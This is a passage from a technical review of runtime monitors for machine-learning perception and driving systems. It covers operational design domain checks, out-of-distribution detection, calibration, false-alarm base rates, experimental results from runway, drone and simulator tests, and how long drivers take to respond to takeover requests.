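Forecasting the time to the limit makes more sense. If an attribute has value *x* and is moving towards its limit *L* at a rate *r*, the time left is (*L* − *x*)/*r*, and the system can raise an alert when this falls below the time the operator needs. The forecast works well for altitude or the distance to the end of a mapped motorway, but badly for anything that changes suddenly or that the sensors measure noisily, because the estimated rate then fluctuates. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a more general approach,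 in which a monitor learns from sequences of observations to predict that the system is about to leave its ODD.

### Conditions that no sensor measures

Some conditions that an engineer can write into an ODD are hard to measure directly, such as cloudiness or "urban environment". Torens and colleagues point out that a sensor may also struggle to tell cobblestones from concrete. Sometimes a rule can define the condition in measurable terms. In one language for writing ODDs, for example, light rain can mean that droplet size and rainfall rate are both below set values. In other cases the system has to get its information from outside, such as from a weather service, whose data may be out of date or describe an airport 20 km away.

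If the sensor for an attribute is missing or has failed, the monitor cannot determine whether the system is inside its ODD. Torens and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning component then cannot be used safely. This cautious conclusion makes the monitor's sensors as important as the component's own.

The runway system of Dario and colleagues has such a gap. Its ODD requires clear daylight with no fog or rain, but their images came without weather or lighting data, so the ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and angles. An approach in thick fog would pass its check.

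Some conditions are missing from the list. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie within every listed limit but would count as outside if the engineers had listed one more parameter. In their flight example, an aircraft at Mach 0.3 produces the response expected at Mach 0.225, although both speed and altitude are within limits. The smoke in the earlier motorway example is similar. If nobody listed smoke, no trigger exists for it, even though a restrictive ODD formally excludes it. A monitor that examines the input itself may detect conditions the list left out.

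### Comparing the input with the training data

A model's measured accuracy on test data applies in later use only if the new inputs come from the same distribution. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, therefore treats a check on the input distribution as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee.

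An image consists of millions of pixel values, so a monitor usually starts by reducing it to a few numbers. Torens and colleagues calculate four for each image from their drone: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the proportion of pixels that lie on an edge. They calculate the same numbers for the training images, fit a curve to each distribution, and set cut-offs in the tails, where training examples are scarce. At runtime, the simplest version of the monitor flags an image if any of its four numbers is beyond a cut-off. If each check flags 1 per cent of familiar images, the four together can flag up to 4 per cent.

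Checking each number separately can miss an unusual combination. For example, bright images from a motorway camera might usually contain many edges, because sunlight sharpens shadows and lane markings. Sunlit fog produces a bright image with few edges. Its brightness and edge count may each be within the normal range, but the combination is rare in the training data.

The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account. If *x* is the list of numbers for the new image, *μ* their averages over the training images and *C* their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the distance is

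*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

For a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. Suppose brightness and edge count have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. An image of sunlit fog, two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in edge count, has a distance of about 6.3. If both numbers follow a bell curve, a cut-off of about 3.0 accepts 99 per cent of familiar images, so the monitor would accept the sharp, bright image and flag the fog.

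Engineers can also apply the same formula in a model's feature space, to the values calculated in the network's inner layers rather than to brightness or edges. Researchers often call this out-of-distribution detection too, but Dario and colleagues class it as out-of-model-scope monitoring, because unusual values could come either from an unusual image or from an error in how the network processed an ordinary one.

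Another approach uses a separate network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress each training image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The monitor calculates the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the input *x* and the rebuilt image *x̂*. Since the network was trained only on the training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. But plain images are easy to rebuild, so a uniformly grey view of fog may produce a smaller error than a familiar but cluttered street.

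All of these methods are better at detecting changes in how a scene looks than changes in what it contains. A horse on the motorway barely alters the brightness or entropy of an image. To detect that the horse is unfamiliar, the monitor needs some representation of the objects in the scene, which makes it a machine-learning system that will also miss some cases.

### Looking for errors inside the model

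An out-of-model-scope monitor can check the model's internal values before checking its output. In Dario and colleagues' runway system, the monitor uses the values in the last layer before the output. During training, the engineers collect these values for every runway that the model detects correctly, sort them into groups, and draw the smallest box around each group. Each box is defined by a minimum and a maximum for each value. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

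Box monitors work better when their boxes are built only from correct detections. Guérin and colleagues found that the few training images a model gets wrong tend to be outliers, which stretch the boxes and let later errors through. Leaving them out slightly raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught, from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in a different sense. There, an image is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the features its position estimate depends on. If those features are absent, the system should discard the estimate. An image could look normal and produce a confident output without activating any of them. The method relies on engineers having correctly identified the features beforehand.

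Other monitors, like the landing aid's rule against sudden sideways jumps, check whether successive outputs are consistent with each other. A car shouldn't vanish for one frame and return in the next, and a runway shouldn't change shape. These checks need little computation and are easy to explain, but someone has to write them for each application, and they can't detect an error that stays the same from frame to frame.

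### Confidence and calibration

Most classification networks already produce something that looks like a confidence number. The network calculates a score *z* for each possible label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual measure of confidence. Suppose the software that misread the overturned trailer gave scores of 6 for sky, 1 for vehicle and 0 for road. Softmax turns the 6 into a probability of 99 per cent. This probability reflects how far the score for "sky" exceeds the others, and the formula does not ensure that it is calibrated.

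Temperature scaling is a simple correction for this. Engineers divide every score by the same number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

They choose the *T* that makes the confidence best fit the results on labelled images they did not use for training. With *T* = 2, the trailer's 99 per cent becomes 88 per cent. The label is still "sky", because dividing all the scores by *T* doesn't change which is largest. For a model with only two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the images from most to least doubtful either. The confidence is more accurate, but a monitor with a suitably adjusted threshold would flag exactly the same images and so find no more errors.

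Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Engineers sort *N* predictions into groups with similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in group *m*. Suppose 800 predictions have an average confidence of 95 per cent and 90 per cent of them are correct, while another 200 have an average confidence of 60 per cent and half are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

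A low calibration error can be misleading. The same model is right in 820 of the 1,000 cases, so if it reported 82 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but a monitor could not use those reports to separate good outputs from bad ones. Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration in particular conditions. If the model is slightly underconfident in daylight and badly overconfident at dusk, the two errors can cancel out in a test that mixes both conditions.

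The system by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance estimates how likely an object detector is to work correctly in current conditions. It uses a network of conditional probabilities to combine uncertainty about the model and its training data with current measurements of conditions such as fog and light. The same detector therefore gets a lower estimate in fog than in clear weather. The estimate can only be as good as the probabilities that engineers put into the network.

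### Disagreement and prediction sets

Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is a set of networks that do the same task but start training from different random values, and compare their answers. Suppose five networks estimate how far an aircraft is to the right of the runway's centre line. If they give 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m, the standard deviation is about 0.16 m and the crew can probably use the average. If they give −3, 1, 2, 6 and 9 m, the standard deviation is about 4.6 m and the average of 3 m is unreliable.

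Disagreement between the networks tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs, because the data did not train the networks to agree there. But they can also agree on a wrong answer. If all five learned from images with few overturned trailers, they might all misclassify one as sky. Running five networks also takes about five times the computing power of running one. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running a single network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random.

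Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. In the most common version, engineers set aside *n* labelled images and score each by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its correct label. For the set to omit the correct label no more than a fraction *ε* of the time, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. With 999 images and *ε* = 5 per cent, this is the 950th score. If that score is 0.93, the set for each new image contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 7 per cent.

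If the model gives 70 per cent to sky, 25 per cent to vehicle and 5 per cent to road, the set is {sky, vehicle}. A system that can't rule out a vehicle should slow down, and a monitor can treat any set with more than one label as a reason for an alert. For the overturned trailer, though, the model gives 99 per cent to sky, so the set is just {sky}. The guarantee permits this error because it allows 5 per cent of the sets to be wrong, whichever images they belong to. It also doesn't apply to each kind of weather separately. If 90 per cent of the images are clear and their sets are right 98 per cent of the time, the overall rate reaches 95 per cent even if the sets for the foggy 10 per cent are right only 68 per cent of the time.

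The guarantee also depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that any order of the new image and the set-aside images is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled pack. If engineers collected their images on dry days and the car drives into snow, the assumption fails and the 95 per cent no longer holds. A conformal monitor is therefore least trustworthy at an ODD exit, which is when the operator most needs it, so there is good reason to run an ODD monitor alongside it. Video is also a problem because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 999 consecutive frames contain much less information than 999 separate scenes.

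Christensen and colleagues use conformal calibration for another purpose, to set the threshold for including a condition in their data-built ODD. Engineers choose what share of acceptable conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, and the calibration sets the threshold to match. This limits false alarms but not how many unacceptable conditions the ODD wrongly includes.

### Thresholds and persistence filters

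Whatever the method, the monitor compares a number with a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Torens and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and availability. When the monitor rejects more images, the remaining detections are more reliable, but the system more often has no detection.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a rejected output. The landing aid could discard one estimate in a hundred without the crew noticing, unless each discarded estimate set off an alert.

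The landing aid's engineers might require several low values in a row. This is a persistence filter, which passes on a warning only if it lasts. At 10 frames a second, requiring 15 flagged frames in a row delays the alert by 1.5 s. In the earlier fog example, this filter would reduce the driver's time between the alert and the fog from 6 s to 4.5 s.

Such a filter does not remove false alarms that last. If low sun triggers the monitor for ten seconds, the filter only delays the false alert. It can also delay true alerts by more than 1.5 s. If the monitor flags 95 per cent of frames after the car enters the fog, and each frame is independent, the chance that it flags all of the first 15 is only 46 per cent, and any missed frame restarts the count. Requiring flags on 12 of the last 15 frames instead raises the chance of an alert within 1.5 s to over 99 per cent.

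The system also needs a rule for ending the alert. With a single threshold, a value that hovers around it turns the alert on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. The usual remedy is two thresholds. For instance, the alert might start when confidence falls below 60 per cent and end only when confidence rises above 80 per cent. Torens and colleagues mention chattering when discussing switches between a machine-learning function and its backup, and they leave open whether the function should resume at all after a failure. In their design, the pilot sees the camera picture, a warning light and a count of images rejected over the last 30 s. The pilot can use these to judge whether a problem is lasting, although this takes attention during a landing.

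### Why most alerts can be false

Even a monitor that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alerts if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a fleet of cars drives for 1,000,000 one-minute segments, nearly 17,000 hours, and 100 of those segments contain an ODD exit. The monitor detects 95 per cent of the exits and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other segments.

The monitor raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, which come from 1 per cent of the remaining 999,900 segments. Of the 10,094 alerts, 0.9 per cent are true. A driver would get an alert about every 100 minutes of driving, but a true one only every 175 hours. This matters because frequent false alerts affect how people respond to true ones.

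The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = *d b* / [*d b* + *f* (1 − *b*)],

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the share of segments that contain an exit, or base rate. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
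| Monitor detects every exit | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Exits 100 times as common | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Cutting false alarms to a hundredth of their number makes about half the alerts true. Using the monitor where the system often leaves its domain, such as on a route that crosses the domain's edge several times a day, has the same effect. Detecting a larger share of exits barely raises the proportion of true alerts.

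Adding monitors can help or hurt, depending on how engineers combine them. If two monitors each detect 95 per cent of problems with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent, alerting only when both agree cuts false alarms to 0.01 per cent but lowers detection to about 90 per cent. Alerting when either one detects a problem improves detection but nearly doubles false alarms. In practice, the monitors' mistakes are seldom independent, because the same condition, such as low sun, can affect both. Dario and colleagues let any of their three monitors raise the alert. In their runway test, this caught about half of the detector's errors but also needlessly rejected about 31 per cent of all images.

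If half the segments in a test set contained an exit, the test would not reveal the problem, because the same monitor would produce 95 true alerts for every false one.

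## How well monitors perform in tests on recorded data, in simulation and in flight

A monitor's published score means little without the test conditions. Researchers have tested monitors on synthetic and recorded images, in driving simulators and on a drone. Most tests count the errors a monitor catches and the good outputs it rejects, but fewer measure how early the alert comes.

### Runway images

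In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on the same task. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, to draw a box around the runway in synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training, 1,458 images of 5 runways for validation, and 2,212 images of 79 other runways for testing.

They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, or if the overlap between its box and the true box was less than 70 per cent of the area covered by the two together. The detector got about 20 per cent of the test images wrong by this standard. Most applications require only 50 per cent, so some of these errors are boxes that merely fit loosely.

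The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was on a normal approach: 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, within 4 degrees of the centre line, and within limits on its vertical path, roll, pitch and yaw. The out-of-distribution monitor checked brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor drew boxes around the detector's internal values.

Dario and colleagues score each monitor with three numbers, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the result. Residual hazard is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the result. Availability cost is the share on which the detector is right but the monitor rejects the result. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

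| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
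| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors cuts the residual hazard by almost half, but they do this by rejecting 41 per cent of the images, and the results they let through are wrong nearly as often as before. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate at 20.2 per cent. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors bring it only slightly below that, and adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two does not lower the error rate at all.

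Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because the gains from each nearly add up when they are combined. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would also reject mostly different ones. Their conclusion that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems is more convincing.

The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the conditions for which the engineers have evidence, even when the detector happens to cope with positions outside them, as it did with many here. The scoring treats every image separately, so it does not show whether rejections come singly or in runs. A crew could ignore one missing position estimate, but ten seconds without estimates near the ground might force them to abandon the landing.

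### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change and they tested only the other two. These are some of the results, converted into shares of the detector's errors:

| Change to the images | Detector's error rate | Images the out-of-distribution monitor rejects | Errors it catches | Errors the out-of-model-scope monitor catches |
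|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Fog, strong | 29% | 95% | 96% | 27% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Random noise, strong | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The out-of-distribution monitor catches every error under strong noise only because it rejects every image. In strong fog it rejects 95 per cent of images, although the detector is still right on 71 per cent of them. These rejections count as lost availability, but the written ODD excludes fog, so a pilot might well want the alert.

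Frosted blur is more worrying because, at medium strength, it nearly doubles the detector's error rate, while the monitor rejects about as many images as it does when nothing is wrong. For most of the affected images, the monitor gives no warning of the failure. The out-of-model-scope monitor does no better, and strong noise almost disables it, probably because the noise disrupts the internal values it relies on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out plainly abnormal images before the detector runs.

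### A drone over a landing pad

In October 2022, Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested their monitor in flight. They flew a six-rotor drone, in place of an air taxi, over two landing pads at an airfield near Cochstedt. The camera software looked for people, represented by mannequins. If it found someone on the pad, the landing had to be aborted, and the team demonstrated such an abort.

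A person on the pad, not an ODD exit, triggered the abort. The ODD monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and its results went to a screen on the ground. Torens and colleagues measured how the ODD affected the person detector. They do not report the monitor's detection rate or false-alarm rate, or how often an abort was correct.

Twelve flights produced 6,993 images, of which 587 were picked at random and the mannequins in them labelled by hand. Across all flights, the detector's precision, the share of its detections that were real, was 74 per cent. Its recall, the share of mannequins it found, was 51 per cent. For images from inside the ODD alone, precision rose to 96 per cent and recall to 87 per cent.

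The limits on height, speed and camera angle separated good conditions from bad ones much more clearly than the approach limits in the runway test. One reason is that the team deliberately flew well outside them, once at 80 m, against a limit of 50 m, and twice with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, against a limit of 10. These flights show that the detector does badly far outside its ODD, but not whether 50 m is the right limit. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13 per cent of the mannequins. A hovering drone can capture more frames, though that helps less if the same mannequin is hard to see in all of them.

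For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure completely separated the images taken with the tape (at most 0.01) from those taken without it (at least 0.1). Torens and colleagues write in one place that detecting blur this way might be feasible, and in another that their monitoring could easily detect the simulated fault. The more cautious claim is better supported, because a monitor built on the same four measures largely missed the medium frosted blur in the runway test. A raindrop on one corner of the lens would presumably be even harder to detect, since the rest of the image would keep its edges.

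### Predicting crashes in a simulator

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues made an early attempt to predict driving failures several seconds ahead. Their monitor, SelfOracle, relies on the reconstruction error of the camera image. They trained three steering networks in fair conditions on three simulated tracks, then ran 72 simulations at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), most in darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these.

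An alert from SelfOracle counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window of about 3 s that ended more than 4 s before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of these events, up to 6 s ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions.

That false-alarm rate does not hold when the weather changes. For Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network, the engineers set the threshold of one version of the monitor to allow 5 per cent false alarms. The measured rate was 4.2 per cent in normal conditions and 13.4 per cent in altered ones. In the altered conditions, the monitor predicted 149 of 196 events and raised 304 false alarms, roughly one for every 22 s of safe driving. With a stricter threshold, the false-alarm rate was 0.3 per cent in normal conditions and 5.8 per cent in altered ones, but the monitor predicted only 55 per cent of the events.

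It is debatable whether all of those alarms were false. For example, a car that had never trained in snow was driving in snow but did not crash. SelfOracle often correctly detected that the car had left familiar conditions, even though its crash predictions were wrong two times in three.

Later research has mostly moved towards predicting the failure itself, as Guérin and colleagues argued it should. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopts their standard for a good monitor. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes SelfOracle's reconstruction error as only a proxy for the network's true uncertainty, and tests direct estimates of that uncertainty instead.

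A more recent monitor covers the whole driving system. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) connected Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to a simulator and trained a monitor on the messages that pass between Apollo's parts, from detected obstacles to steering commands. The monitor predicts whether the car will collide within 3 s. They tested it on a simulated motorway where other cars cut in, and at a simulated junction where the car had to cross traffic without a protected signal.

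The table gives their results with a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of safe frames. For the junction, it also includes two older methods. One calculates the time to collision from the vehicles' positions and speeds, and the other uses reconstruction error, as SelfOracle does, but on Apollo's messages instead of images. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report.

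| Monitor and setting | Collisions with an alert | Median lead time before the collision | Collision-free runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor, motorway | 25 of 25 | 4.2 s | 42 of 50 |
| New monitor, junction | 98 of 99 | 2.8 s | 26 of 33 |
| Time to collision, junction | 99 of 99 | 1.1 s | 33 of 33 |
| Reconstruction error, junction | 82 of 99 | 3.7 s | 32 of 33 |

The new monitor is clearly better than the older ones, and its lead times are useful for automatic braking. But it also raised an alert in 84 per cent of the motorway runs that ended safely, even though the motorway runs averaged only about 22 s. At 20 frames per second, even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per frame can produce frequent alerts.

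Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduces the number of safe motorway runs with an alert only from 42 to 39, because three frames last just 0.15 s. A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1 per cent of safe frames, works much better at the junction, where only 4 of 33 safe runs then have an alert. The monitor also misses 35 of the 99 collisions.

Cheng and colleagues labelled a frame as unsafe only if a collision followed within 3 s. The 4.2 s is longer than this, so at least half of the motorway alerts began on frames labelled safe. Some of these alerts may have been real early warnings, but others were probably false alarms that happened to come before a crash, since most safe runs also had an alert.

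The choice of new training data improved the monitor more than the amount did. Cheng and colleagues used the monitor's mistakes to choose another six hours of simulated driving, then retrained it. At the same target for false alarms, the share of unsafe frames it flagged rose from 49 to 56 per cent on the motorway and from 65 to 75 per cent at the junction. Random extra driving raised the junction figure to 70 per cent but lowered the motorway figure.

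### Recorded drives and simple signals

Monitors that read a network's internal values are harder to build than monitors that read only its outputs. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether access to those values is worth the extra difficulty. They used recorded driving data and two existing networks, one that maps lanes from seven cameras and one that plans the car's path.

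The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For lane errors averaging over half a metre, monitors that flagged unusual internal values scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A monitor trained on labelled failures, using the same kind of internal values, reached 0.78. One that used only the finished lane map reached 0.825, and adding the internal values did not clearly improve it.

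Results were similar for the planner. A monitor that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924 at predicting large path errors, against 0.868 for one that used internal values. This comparison is partly circular because the error is calculated from the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with failures such as touching the road boundary, and internal values still added no measurable benefit.

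This helps anyone who has to monitor a supplier's network without access to its insides, but the practical gain is modest. The best lane monitor flagged a third of the frames, and the average lane error in the remaining frames was 0.43 m, compared with 0.50 m overall. These scores also do not show how far in advance a monitor would warn of an error, because they rank single frames by the error in each.

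### Leaving the domain

Crashes are easier to study than ODD exits because a simulator records exactly when they happen, so measured lead times for exits are hard to find. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) accepts that exits are inevitable on open roads and sets out what the maker of an automated truck would have to show, including that the truck classifies road type and snowfall correctly. It outlines a safety argument but reports no test results.

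*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that looks a set number of steps ahead and rejects actions that would leave the car unable to complete its trip. When the monitor looked only one or two steps ahead, it reacted late and often triggered the fallback without saving the trip. The paper recommends four steps. On drives with no faults, however, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8 per cent of actions and triggered the fallback 1.5 times on average, compared with 2 per cent and 0.33 times for an eight-step monitor. The success rates are all multiples of one sixth, to the precision given, which suggests very few drives per setting, so the choice of four steps is tentative.

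### Why the results rarely carry over to the road

Researchers tend to test monitors on changes that are easy to produce. Stocco and colleagues used a simulator in which rain and snow went from weakest to strongest and back every 60 s. Dario and colleagues applied one corruption at a time to whole images. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on the same two kinds of traffic scene, with different starting positions and speeds. A high score in such a test shows that the monitor can detect those changes, but gives little idea of how it would handle a combination such as a wet road at dusk with a dirty lens.

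Thresholds also transfer badly to new data. In the runway test, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19 per cent of unaltered images, though a 1 per cent cut-off on each of its four measures should reject far fewer familiar ones. The extra rejections were apparently caused by new runways and by approach positions absent from the training set. Similarly, in *RESCUE* (2026), a robot-arm monitor tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on one set of runs reached 26.5 per cent on others.

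One remedy is to let the monitor keep adjusting after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests this on simulated robot tasks. The adjusting monitor had false-alarm rates of 8 to 9 per cent, compared with up to 23 per cent for one with a fixed threshold. When several conditions changed together, the adjusting monitor's rate also rose, to between 19 and 37 per cent. Such a monitor learns from outcomes, and it is usually possible to tell whether a robot arm completed a task. When a driver takes over a car after an alert, there is no record of whether the car would have crashed, so the monitor has less to learn from. A monitor that adjusts itself in service would also be difficult to certify under EASA's current restrictions.

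Monitors can also score well for reasons unrelated to failure. If failed attempts at a task last longer than successful ones, a risk score that grows with time will separate them well. *RESCUE* found that correcting for this lowered an AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. Some newer measures reward early alerts. *ReAP* (2026), for example, uses the average time of the first alarm as a fraction of the run, and counts a missed failure as 1. But a fraction is hard to translate into a driver's lead time, because an alarm halfway through a 20 s run leaves 10 s of the run, while one halfway through a 4 s run leaves only 2 s.

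An alert classed as early may still come too late to help. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful attempt would have ended, but notes that the failure may already be unrecoverable by then. *RESCUE* compares the time of the alarm with the last moment at which stopping would have helped. For one robot controller, alarms at random times came too late in about 73 per cent of the recoverable failures, and on one set of tasks a trained monitor's timing was no better than random.

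None of these experiments measured how people responded to the alerts. Cheng and colleagues based their 3 s window on research into automatic interventions just before a crash, such as tightening the seat belts. That is enough time for a seat belt, but UN Regulation 157 normally requires a car to give its driver at least 10 s to take over before it begins to stop. Drivers who learned that most junctions set off an alert might also respond more slowly to an alert that preceded a collision.

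## How long people take to respond to a takeover request

In the fog example, the driver had 6 s between the alert and the edge of the fog. More than a hundred experiments have measured how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request, and most of their averages are well under 6 s. But the slowest drivers take several times as long as the average, and drivers first act well before they are driving normally again.

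Most of the experiments share a design. A volunteer sits in a driving simulator and does a distracting secondary task, such as reading a magazine, while the automation drives along a virtual motorway. At a set time before the car reaches an obstacle or some other limit of the automation, the system issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The researchers record when the driver looks up, touches the wheel, and steers or brakes. They judge the quality of the driving by measures such as how hard the driver brakes, how close the car comes to others and how well it keeps to its lane.

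### When a takeover begins to count

An ISO standard defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way.

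The time to the first conscious input is a more useful measure than the time to get the hands and feet into position, which is largely a reflex and takes about as long in any situation. However, a conscious input can still be wrong, such as an emergency stop in front of a lorry when the next lane is free. A driver could touch the wheel after 1.5 s, brake after 3 s and still be steering unsteadily after 20 s.

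### Lead times of 5 and 7 seconds

Gold, Damböck and colleagues ran an early and influential version of the experiment in a BMW simulator (*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, 2013). The car drove itself at up to 120 km/h while 32 BMW employees did a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an accident blocking the lane, and the system immediately issued a takeover request. At that moment, half the drivers were 5 s from the accident and half were 7 s away. A separate group drove the same route manually, without any warning.

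| | 5 s lead time | 7 s lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first conscious braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first conscious steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 s instead of 5 s used more than half of the extra 2 s before acting and the rest for the manoeuvre. In the 5 s group, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of drivers in each group checked their blind spot. Nobody hit another car because the next lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues note that there could have been accidents in both groups if there had been traffic in it.

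Seven seconds has since become a common lead time for takeover requests. Alexander Eriksson, in his thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, suggests that this experiment and a similar one inspired later researchers to use it. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the request still comes 7 s before a collision. But the original results don't show that 7 s is enough. With 7 s, drivers coming out of automation produced about three times the peak acceleration of manual drivers, and twice that of manual drivers who had only 5 s.

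### What changes the average

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60 s countdown, and one of the shortest came from an experiment where drivers only had to brake for a red stop sign.

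The most informative part of the analysis compares conditions within the same study, which removes many of the differences between simulators and volunteers:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer lead time | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
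| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of traffic is also disputed, as a later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associates higher traffic volumes with shorter takeover times. Traffic could plausibly lengthen takeover times by giving drivers more to check, or shorten them by making the situation feel more urgent.

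Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of lead time by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. Given more time, drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take over. A slow response can therefore be sensible, and drivers may respond quickly only because they have no choice. Like Zhang and colleagues, we conclude that it would be a mistake to design a system for the lowest possible average response time.

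Urgency makes people respond faster only up to a point. In an experiment by Payre and colleagues, which Eriksson's thesis reviews, drivers given a lead time of 2 s took 4.3 s on average to respond, more than 2 s too late.

### Drivers with no deadline

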